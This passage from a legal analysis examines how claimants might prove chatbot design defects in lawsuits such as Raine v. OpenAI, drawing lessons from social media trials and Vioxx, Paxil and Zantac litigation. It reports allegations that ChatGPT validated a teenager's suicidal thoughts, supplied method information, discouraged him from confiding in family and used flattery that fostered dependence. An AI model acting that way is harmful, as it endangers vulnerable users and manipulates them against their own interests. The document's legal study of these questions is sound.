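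Disclosure also needs care. Lawyers questioning the implant panel wanted the scientists' private notes, a request two of the scientists found intrusive. Judge Pointer let two lawyers from each side see copies of any notes they requested, but they needed his permission to use them. A judge could do the same with a chatbot's raw test results, but should probably add one technical specialist for each side, because the lawyers might not recognise a mistake.

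Reisinger prefers Judge Jones's approach of using experts at a preliminary hearing, arguing that it best balances scientific accuracy against the parties' control of their cases and impartial decision-making. It is faster, which matters when a developer may replace a model within months. But it can keep disagreement from the jury. Judge Jones's epidemiologist partly supported the claimants, and no jury heard that view. For a disputed safeguard, a Rule 706 expert who testifies openly seems the better choice unless the judge only needs help with technical terms.

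How the judge words the questions for the expert may protect the jury's role more than any of these procedures. An expert who answers "Was this chatbot reasonably designed?" has largely decided the case. A judge could instead ask how often the chatbot gives harmful replies with and without the safeguard, how many harmless conversations the safeguard interrupts, how uncertain those figures are, and whether other competent specialists would dispute them. The jury would still decide how many interrupted conversations are worth accepting to prevent one serious injury.

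## How have courts handled AI design claims so far?

No jury has yet returned a verdict on the design of a language model, although one has judged Tesla's Autopilot in *Benavides*. By early December 2026 judges had mostly decided preliminary matters, such as which court should hear a case and which documents the public may read. The defendants in the best-known early chatbot lawsuit settled before trial. Social media companies have faced juries over similar claims, and those trials give some idea of how much a company's own research can help a claimant.

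### The ChatGPT cases

The largest group of injury and death claims against OpenAI is in San Francisco Superior Court. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate lawsuits from across California before one judge, and his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) listed twelve cases. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some claimants lost relatives to suicide, and others say that ChatGPT fed their own delusions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit in which a family blames the chatbot's advice for a student's overdose.

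OpenAI supported coordination, while two claimants, including the Raine family, opposed it. Sharing costs should help the claimants. Split among 33 claimants, the three million test runs priced earlier at $600,000 would cost each about $18,000. But coordination can also delay those who sued first. Murphy's order froze the cases and barred discovery motions until a coordinating judge took over.

On 13 April 2026, two other judges made narrower rulings involving OpenAI, and neither decided whether it had designed ChatGPT with reasonable care. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, sued in federal court while a state case over his mother's death was already under way. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). In the other ruling,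 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running the GPT-4o model. His parents sued that August. They allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim strict product liability and negligence, and argue that GPT-4o fails both California's consumer-expectations test and its risk-benefit test.

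In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also argued that his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and pointed to terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, according to TechSpot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

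The misuse defence looks weak insofar as it depends on foreseeability, because OpenAI had written detailed instructions for conversations about suicide and so plainly expected people to have them. Its point about the 100 referrals is better, but it doesn't contradict the family's case. ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline many times and still given dangerous replies at other times. Adam's parents say he was sending more than 300 messages a day near the end, so even 100 referrals would be a small share of the replies. Where the referrals came in the conversations matters more than how many there were.

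The answer to that is in the transcripts of Adam's chats. OpenAI (2025) said the family had quoted them selectively, and filed them under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Apart from the transcripts, the complaint relies mostly on OpenAI's published documents and press reports. The family's lawyers also say that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. That suggests OpenAI could have detected the danger. But a jury would need to know which scores triggered action inside ChatGPT at the time, and how many users in no danger would have sent messages with the same scores.

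### The design choices under attack

The Raines attack three decisions in particular. The records that could prove or refute their allegations are largely OpenAI's.

| Decision | What the Raines allege | Records that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter testing | OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event | The original test plan, the tests staff dropped, and any objections to the launch date |
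| New rules for conversations about self-harm | OpenAI replaced refusals with instructions to keep talking | Reasons for the change, training examples based on each set of rules, and test results before and after |
| Features that prolong use | Memory, human-like warmth and flattery made users dependent | Experiments on users with and without each feature, and the measures OpenAI used to choose between versions |

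The family's strongest figures on testing come from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a self-harm test with single prompts, but 73.5 per cent on a test with longer conversations. OpenAI also acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation got longer.

Single-prompt tests can miss a problem even if the safeguards never weaken. If each reply has an independent probability *q* of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in *n* is

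$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A model that failed once in 1,000 replies would look nearly perfect on single prompts, but it would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once over 300 replies.

Developers often choose difficult test conversations, so real users may meet failures much less often than the 73.5 per cent score suggests. The score appeared four months after Adam's death and fifteen months after GPT-4o's launch, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew at either time. The 2024 test records would establish that. If OpenAI ran long conversations then and saw similar results, it knew of the danger, but if it ran none, the family can argue that it skipped an obvious test. OpenAI might reply that few developers ran such tests in 2024, but under *The T.J. Hooper*, following industry custom is not a complete defence.

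A rushed schedule is not enough by itself. The family would also have to show that a longer one would probably have revealed the problem and led OpenAI to fix it.

**Rules on self-harm.** In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse certain kinds of content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with a document called the Model Spec. It now told ChatGPT to give distressed users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations.

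The family reads the 2022 guidelines as requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the text covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which might not include a teenager saying that he felt suicidal. The 2025 rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so if it did what the family alleges, it broke those rules too. The more serious defect may therefore be in how OpenAI trained and tested the model to follow its rules, which only the internal records can show.

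It is also unclear whether flat refusals would be safer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Turning them all away could also cause harm. In September 2025, a group of clinicians had proposed a compromise in which ChatGPT would immediately say it was not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. That seems a more promising alternative design than the 2022 rule, though a claimant would still need evidence that it works.

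The Raines point out that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. This shows that OpenAI could make it refuse, but a request for a book's text is easier to recognise than a user's despair. The 377 flagged messages are better evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the danger.

**Features that prolong use.** The family quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died. The admission may help show how OpenAI trained its models, but it is weak evidence about the version Adam used.

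His parents also allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February rule change. One person's history isn't enough to separate the effect of a new rule from that of a worsening illness. If OpenAI gave a feature to randomly chosen users and withheld it from others, its results could show whether the feature increased use and perhaps also messages about self-harm.

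### Is a chatbot a product?

The most important early ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the case proceed against both the app's developer and Google, which had allegedly helped develop it (ABC7 News, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025). Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

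Judges assume that a claimant's allegations are true when deciding whether a case can proceed, so Conway made no finding that the app was defective. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the case produced no verdict or appeal.

Conway's distinction works well for features such as age checks, memory or a rule that ends a conversation. It is harder to apply to a language model's replies, because the model's design consists largely of what it tends to write.

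*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, and OpenAI makes that argument in the San Francisco cases. If Judge Schulman accepts it, the families would have to rely mainly on negligence and could no longer use *Barker* to make OpenAI justify its design.

### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without alerting the police, and the attacker had opened another. Seven lawsuits followed in April. According to Michigan Public (2026), families allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged the attacker nor directed her to real-world help.

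The claim about reporting depends on OpenAI's records of the June ban, including who reviewed the account and what they recommended. Those records would be little help in judging whether a different design would have responded better. An expert would need the conversations and a working copy of the model to judge that.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to make the conversations public on 8 December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had asked to keep them secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. law restricting disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons. The police had not asked for secrecy, the provincial government opposed it, and much of the material had already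 appeared in the press. She withheld conversations containing advice about weapons and explosives while the parties work out a narrower sealing proposal.

She also rejected the claimants' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She reasoned that ChatGPT's responses to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems were "a central issue in these cases".

The parties already had the conversations, so the order gives these claimants no new evidence. It could be more helpful to claimants elsewhere, who need something specific to justify a request for records. Corey Pickett's lawyers, for example, supported their request by pointing to faults in another DNA program. A published conversation in which a safeguard failed could serve the same purpose, though it would not show how often safeguards fail.

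Corley's treatment of the Stored Communications Act could also matter because the Act, where it applies, generally prevents civil litigants from getting the contents of messages directly from the company that holds them. She found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT, so another judge could decide differently after hearing better arguments. OpenAI is also fighting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the attack, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

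### What the states have to prove

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, using the same outside lawyers. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

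A deception claim avoids some of the hardest problems in *Raine*. The states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its tests showed, and generally don't have to prove that a safer design would have saved a particular person. The GPT-4o test scores could be more useful to them than to the Raines, if OpenAI knew of the poor results while it was making the claims. But a state could win without establishing that the design was unreasonable, because a company can exaggerate the safety of a reasonably safe product. A state could also lose a deception claim over a dangerous product if the company described it honestly.

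Nine state courts may now examine much the same evidence and disagree about it. (Some claimants want a broader remedy. Nonprofits sued five developers in November to block further frontier development, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported.)

### What the social media trials proved

Social media cases are several years ahead of those over AI design. Thousands of claimants allege that companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designed their platforms to be addictive and so harmed children's mental health. Their lawyers have obtained internal research that outsiders could not have produced.

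In 2020 Meta researchers ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and has said the study's method was flawed. Earlier research, leaked in 2021, found that 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

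This research was strong evidence that Meta knew of a possible problem, but weaker evidence about any one child. A survey can't show what caused someone's distress, and people who leave Facebook as part of a study may expect to feel better. The research also tested stopping use altogether, so it couldn't show whether a redesigned feed would have prevented the harm.

A Los Angeles jury nevertheless found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in March 2026, in the case of a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The New Mexico case is the closer model for the state suits against OpenAI.

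The Los Angeles judge had earlier dismissed the strict product liability claims, partly because the platforms were not tangible products, but allowed negligence claims. The jury therefore found for the claimant even though *Barker* did not ease the claimant's burden of proof. The verdict should reassure the ChatGPT families if Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, but it doesn't show which features a jury would consider unreasonable.

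Causation is still undecided for every other claimant. Lawyers preparing for the next trials argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Developers will raise similar questions about chatbot users who were already ill.

A federal judge also mostly refused to decide the states' case against Meta without a trial, and scheduled one for August 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind her, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled with the states that month. A settlement can change a company's behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the old design was defective.

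### Earlier versions and later fixes

Claimants in chatbot cases seem to have a long series of working alternatives to point to, which claimants suing makers of loaders rarely had. If an earlier version refused dangerous requests or a later one handles them better, the developer can hardly argue that a safer design was impossible.

But versions differ in many ways at once. An older model may have been safer because it was less capable, and a newer one may depend on methods nobody had when the developer released the product. The best comparison is between the model and the same model with one safeguard changed. The public can't easily make that comparison with GPT-4o because OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

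Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also bars claimants from using a company's later improvements to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning, if those improvements would have made the earlier injury less likely. The rule's main purpose is to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs. A judge may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes its feasibility. A careful developer will therefore concede that a safeguard was feasible and argue that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

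The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it doesn't exclude OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, which came before Adam's death. It could exclude the parental controls that OpenAI announced after his parents sued. Test results may fall outside the rule even if they came after the injury. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a study made after a crash was not itself a remedial measure. By that reasoning, a jury could see GPT-4o's 73.5 per cent score without hearing that GPT-5 did better.

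*Raine* is in state court, so California's rule on later fixes applies. Under that rule, plaintiffs can't use later fixes to prove negligence, but the Supreme Court of California held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence. Whether ChatGPT is a product may therefore also determine how freely the families can use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence.

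*Ault*'s reasoning fits chatbots fairly well. Developers release new versions for commercial reasons and would probably do so regardless of the evidence rules. The inference that an improvement shows the earlier version was defective is weaker, because a developer that improves its product every few months would always seem to have been selling a defective one.

### Judging a risk after the harm

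Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an event was more likely once they know it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how it affects judgments of negligence.

The researchers asked one group of participants to decide, as if at a hearing before any flood, whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding near a drawbridge. Another group heard much the same evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. They told participants that the precaution was justified if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent, a version of the Hand formula.

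Of the people judging beforehand, 24 per cent thought the city should take the precaution, while 57 per cent of those judging afterwards found the city negligent. A third group, also judging afterwards, was warned about hindsight and told to consider other ways events might have turned out, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the others judging afterwards.

The participants read a simplified case and did not deliberate like a real jury, so the gap in court may differ from 33 percentage points. The warning's failure is more worrying, because a judge's most obvious remedy is to tell jurors to ignore the outcome.

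Hindsight is a particular danger with chatbot transcripts. Jurors in *Raine* would read 377 flagged messages knowing the outcome, whereas OpenAI's staff, had they looked, would have seen one troubled user among perhaps a million that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has guessed that about 1,500 people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT and still die. He based the figure on worldwide suicide rates and ChatGPT's share of the population, not on data about users. His guess and OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users showing explicit signs of risk together imply a death rate of very roughly 1 in 800.

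A low probability of death doesn't excuse inaction. If the court values each death at $5 million, as in the invented example, the expected loss is about $6,250 per user at risk. A safeguard that prevented only one death in a hundred would be worth about $62 per user, which is probably more than the cost of interrupting a conversation, unless the interruption itself did harm. The claimants can therefore argue their case well without claiming that Adam's death was predictable. Claimants have a harder task in the shooting cases, where OpenAI argues, according to Law360, that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned.

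*Barker* allows some hindsight, but jurors still have to estimate how likely the harm was and should not treat it as certain because it occurred. Forecasts and test results from before the release are the best protection against this mistake, since nobody writing them knew the outcome. Jurors could use them to clear a developer that measured a risk and reasonably judged it small, or to find against one whose staff had predicted the injury.

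## What did drug litigation reveal about company-held data?

Drug makers faced disputes over their internal research long before social media companies did. In the best-documented case, lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx uncovered about 20 million pages of Merck documents, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. The documents showed outsiders how Merck had counted deaths and heart attacks, and when its staff knew the totals. But the regulator already had many of the raw figures, and most juries still sided with the company.

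### The missing heart attacks

Merck launched Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Merck designed it to avoid the ulcers and bleeding that older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen can cause, and ran a trial called VIGOR to prove this advantage. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (2000) reports that the trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx patients had fewer ulcers and bleeds but more heart attacks.

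The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, but the article left out three heart attacks, all among Vioxx patients. Five years later, the journal's editors gave the figures with and without those three heart attacks in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk | 95 per cent confidence interval |
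| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| With the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |

The omission affected a secondary claim more. The article had suggested that the extra risk depended on whether patients already needed aspirin to protect their hearts, which was reassuring for those who did not. All three missing cases were in this latter group, and adding them raised its relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00, although the numbers were still too small to rule out chance.

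The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made updated data public. They assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. Then lawyers in the Vioxx litigation subpoenaed a memo dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two authors had known four and a half months before publication. According to Chemistry World, Merck explained that the heart attacks happened after the trial's cut-off date. Researchers do need a cut-off, or they could stop counting whenever the totals suited them. But the authors revised the article twice after learning of the heart attacks and could have reported them separately.

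Merck also argued that Vioxx was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial alone could not show whether this was true. But for a harmless drug to look five times as risky as naproxen, naproxen would have to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, it would have to prevent 40 per cent. Observational studies later estimated the reduction at about 14 per cent.

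### What Merck told the regulator

Senator Charles Grassley (2004) said at a hearing that Merck finished VIGOR in March 2000 and sent the findings to the FDA that June. He said the agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001 and the drug's label changed in April 2002. The FDA's limited authority contributed to the delay. An FDA official told senators that the agency could not dictate a label's wording and had negotiated over the heart warning for more than a year, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*. Graham (2004), who worked for the FDA and thought it should have banned the high dose, complained in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* that the new text was not even in the "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed that dose.

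Merck initially gave the FDA a less alarming count of another set of deaths than the one it had internally. These deaths occurred in trials comparing Vioxx with a placebo in older people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from the lawsuits to compare an internal analysis of April 2001 with the report that Merck sent the FDA three months later.

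| Deaths, Vioxx against placebo | Internal analysis, April 2001 | Report to the FDA, July 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed trial | 13 against 3 | 14 against 8 |
| Continuing trial | 21 against 9 | 15 against 9 |
| Both trials | 34 against 12 | 29 against 17 |
| Ratio of death rates | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The difference came from the rules for counting deaths. The April analysis used the *intention-to-treat* method, which counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even after they stop taking the drug. In July, Merck counted deaths in the continuing trial only if they occurred during treatment or within 14 days of its end. That left six fewer Vioxx deaths and the same number of placebo deaths. For the completed trial, Merck instead included three further months, which added five placebo deaths and one Vioxx death. Either rule might be defensible alone, but using a short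 window for one trial and a long one for the other is harder to justify, particularly because both choices made Vioxx look better.

Merck had an argument for the short window, since it is not obvious that a drug could kill someone long after they stopped taking it. By the end of the continuing trial, 12 patients had died more than 48 weeks after stopping treatment, and 11 of them were Vioxx patients. However, the trials' own plan for analysing safety relied on intention-to-treat, a method that exists partly because a drug's effects can outlast the treatment.

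The FDA noticed a problem even in the July figures, and in December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety monitoring board knew about the excess deaths. Merck replied that there was no such board and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial continued for about two more years, during which 20 more Vioxx patients and 12 more placebo patients died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis.

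The eventual journal articles reported deaths without any statistical tests and described Vioxx as well tolerated. A careful reader of the 2005 article could have added up 41 deaths on Vioxx and 20 on placebo, but could not have known that Merck's own statistician had found a threefold risk four years earlier, which is the kind of evidence a negligence case needs.

Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck, and a spokesman for the company's legal team dismissed the researchers as "people in the pay of trial lawyers", according to *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*. Kronmal's work for the lawyer was a good reason to check the researchers' findings, and they made this easier by posting the documents online. Kronmal's analysis of the completed trials put the increase in deaths at 2.13 times, lower than the 2.99 that Merck's statistician had calculated in 2001.

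### Who wrote the articles?

Joseph Ross and colleagues used the same archive to study authorship, and reported in 2008 that people working for Merck had drafted articles about Vioxx that appeared under academics' names. Fierce Pharma's article *JAMA* noted that such documents usually stay in drug companies' files. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the first author of one Vioxx trial said in 2005 that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, then written the first draft and sent it to him for editing.

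The study by Ross and colleagues had its own faults. A writer for The Rheumatologist searched the archive and confirmed some of the ghostwriting, but found only one document mentioning one of the doctors the study had implicated. It was a grant request that someone else had sent to a different company, and it merely cited the doctor's work. Ross and colleagues had not asked the people they named for a response. If the documents had stayed under seal, that doctor would have had little means of answering the accusation.

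Authorship matters because judges consider published studies when they screen experts. The New Jersey judges could see that Mark Perlin took part in the TrueAllele studies because his name was on them, but ghostwriting hides that kind of involvement.

### Verdicts and settlement

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of a trial testing whether it prevented colon polyps. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reported that 3.5 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9 per cent on placebo. That is one extra heart attack or stroke for about every 60 people treated.

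The first jury, in Texas in August 2005, awarded $253 million to Carol Ernst, whose husband had died of an irregular heartbeat while taking Vioxx. An appeals court overturned the verdict in May 2008, as Fortune's *Merck wins big in Vioxx lawsuits* (2008) reported. By the time Merck settled, juries had found for the company 12 times and for claimants five times, according to New England Biz Law Update (2007).

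Claimants could lose even with strong evidence against the drug because each had to prove that Vioxx caused a particular heart attack. By the same arithmetic as in the chatbot example, the polyp trial's figures imply that Vioxx was responsible for about

$$\frac{3.5-1.9}{3.5}\approx 46\%$$

of the heart attacks and strokes among the patients who took it, just short of "more likely than not". The same calculation with VIGOR's relative risk of 5 gives 80 per cent. Lawyers therefore had good reason to fight over which trial best matched a claimant's dose and medical history, and a smoker with high blood pressure had a harder case than either figure suggests.

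In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx, provided that 85 per cent of claimants accepted. It had already spent $1.2 billion on the litigation. Analysts had once predicted that Vioxx could cost the company as much as $50 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2007), and a law professor told the Los Angeles Times in *Merck’s Vioxx tactic pays off* that the deal was good for Merck. The company still maintained that it had done nothing wrong, and no court ever gave a single answer to whether it had acted reasonably.

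### Sharing the cost of proof

No individual claimant could have paid for this investigation. In *multidistrict litigation*, a panel of judges sends similar federal lawsuits from around the country to one judge, who manages them until trial. That judge usually appoints a committee of the claimants' lawyers to work for all of them. In the Vioxx cases, the committee handled all the federal pre-trial discovery and the settlement talks, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Vioxx Patient Injury Class Action Lawsuit*.

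At one minute a page and $50 an hour, reading 20 million pages would take about 333,000 hours and cost nearly $17 million. A single claimant could not realistically pay that, but split across 27,000 lawsuits it comes to about $620 each. Judges often set aside part of each claimant's recovery to pay for the shared work. Software can now do much of the reading, but claimants would still need people who understand the results.

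The courts refused to let the Vioxx claimants bring a class action, in which one case decides the claims of a whole group, because their circumstances differed too much. The claimants instead pooled the evidence about Merck, but each still needed their own medical evidence. The chatbot cases in San Francisco are similar. Every family could use the same tests of GPT-4o, but each would need an expert to read its own relative's conversations.

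Pooling also puts pressure on everyone to settle, because a settlement lets the lawyers recover their investment, gives the company certainty and clears thousands of cases for the judges. In the Vioxx litigation, four judges pressed the two sides to negotiate.

### Evidence the public never sees

Protective orders and settlements can prevent others from learning what claimants discover. The medical journal's editors first saw the July 2000 memo more than five years later. Psaty and Kronmal needed permission to publish their analysis. If Merck had settled an early lawsuit in 2001 on condition that the claimant's lawyers return its documents, an expert might have known about the 34 deaths but been forbidden to tell the patients still in the trial.

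Some secrecy is justified. Clinical trial files contain medical records, and a company that expects every document to become public will fight harder to withhold each one. A judge can address most of these concerns by having patients' names removed and issuing a protective order that still lets experts report safety problems to the regulator. The judge should include that exception from the start, because both sides may prefer silence by the time they settle.

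The case of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) illustrates why outsiders need the underlying records as well as summaries. Study 329 compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents over eight weeks. The 2001 article on the study implied that paroxetine was safe and effective for depressed adolescents. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. The company settled that year and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

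In 2015 an independent team reanalysed the study and concluded that it had shown neither safety nor effectiveness. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the team had the original case report forms for 34 per cent of the participants. The team found that the original researchers had misclassified some events, for example by recording suicidal behaviour as unstable mood. A table of side effects could not have revealed that error. Others can reasonably dispute individual reclassifications, because the team had to use judgment and saw only a third of the forms.

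The problem continued after the lawsuits. In 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still checking how far flawed older trials had influenced estimates of which drugs work (*Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*).

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by labeling a dangerous reply "emotional support". An expert who received only the developer's totals would repeat the mistake. A random sample of a few hundred original conversations, with the developer's labels attached, would let the expert estimate how often the labels were wrong.

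### Zantac and the judge's view of the science

Vioxx claimants needed Merck's files, but people who blamed the heartburn drug Zantac for their cancers could test the product themselves. They said its active ingredient, ranitidine, exposed them to NDMA, a chemical that may cause cancer, and they hired a laboratory to measure the NDMA. Manufacturers had withdrawn the drug in 2020.

In December 2022, Judge Robin Rosenberg (2022), who managed the federal cases in Florida, excluded the claimants' experts in a 341-page order that examined the laboratory's tests at length. She then ruled against more than 2,450 claimants because they had no reliable expert evidence, according to Winston & Strawn's *Zantac MDL Decision Reinforces Principle that Lack of General Acceptance* (2023).

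In May 2024 Judge Vivian Medinilla of Delaware admitted the same categories of expert opinion. She applied the state's rule on experts "with a liberal thrust favoring admission" (Faegre Drinker, *Message Received*). Nearly 75,000 claims depended on her decision (Fierce Pharma, *Zantac drugmakers notch key win in Delaware as court tosses expert testimony*). For a little over a year, a claimant's prospects depended heavily on which court heard the case.

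The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed her in July 2025, saying that a trial judge "must act as the gatekeeper of expert testimony" (Bloomberg Law, *Delaware Court Sides With Zantac Makers on Cancer Claims*, 2025). The claimants in the federal cases have appealed, arguing that Rosenberg weighed the science herself when she should only have judged the experts' methods, according to Courthouse News. Other claims were still before a Philadelphia judge in November 2026 (O'Brien, *Phila. judge declares recusal issue over in Zantac cases*, 2026).

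Access to the product was not enough for the Zantac claimants. Chatbot claimants could have the same problem if they obtain a model but test it with unrealistic conversations. The two sides could reduce this risk by asking the judge to approve a testing method before anyone sees the results. The judge could then raise any objections while the method can still be changed, and neither side could object merely because it disliked the results.

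### When approval is a defence

The FDA had approved Vioxx, but approval does not normally protect the maker of a brand-name drug from claims that it failed to warn patients. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued the manufacturer. The company argued *pre-emption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so the manufacturer could have obeyed both federal and state law.

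A company can still win if the FDA would have refused the warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), patients said that Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused broken thighbones. The Supreme Court required a manufacturer to show that it "fully informed the FDA of the justifications for the warning" and that the agency said it would not approve the change (quoted in a later petition, Merck 2025). According to Sills Cummis' *Here We Go Again* (2024), a judge decides the question, not a jury, and the defence will not ordinarily succeed.

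Merck didn't succeed, even though the FDA had rejected its proposed text, because a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the rejection letter was ambiguous. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the FDA might have doubted that the drug caused the fractures, or might only have objected that "stress fractures" was the wrong description. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025).

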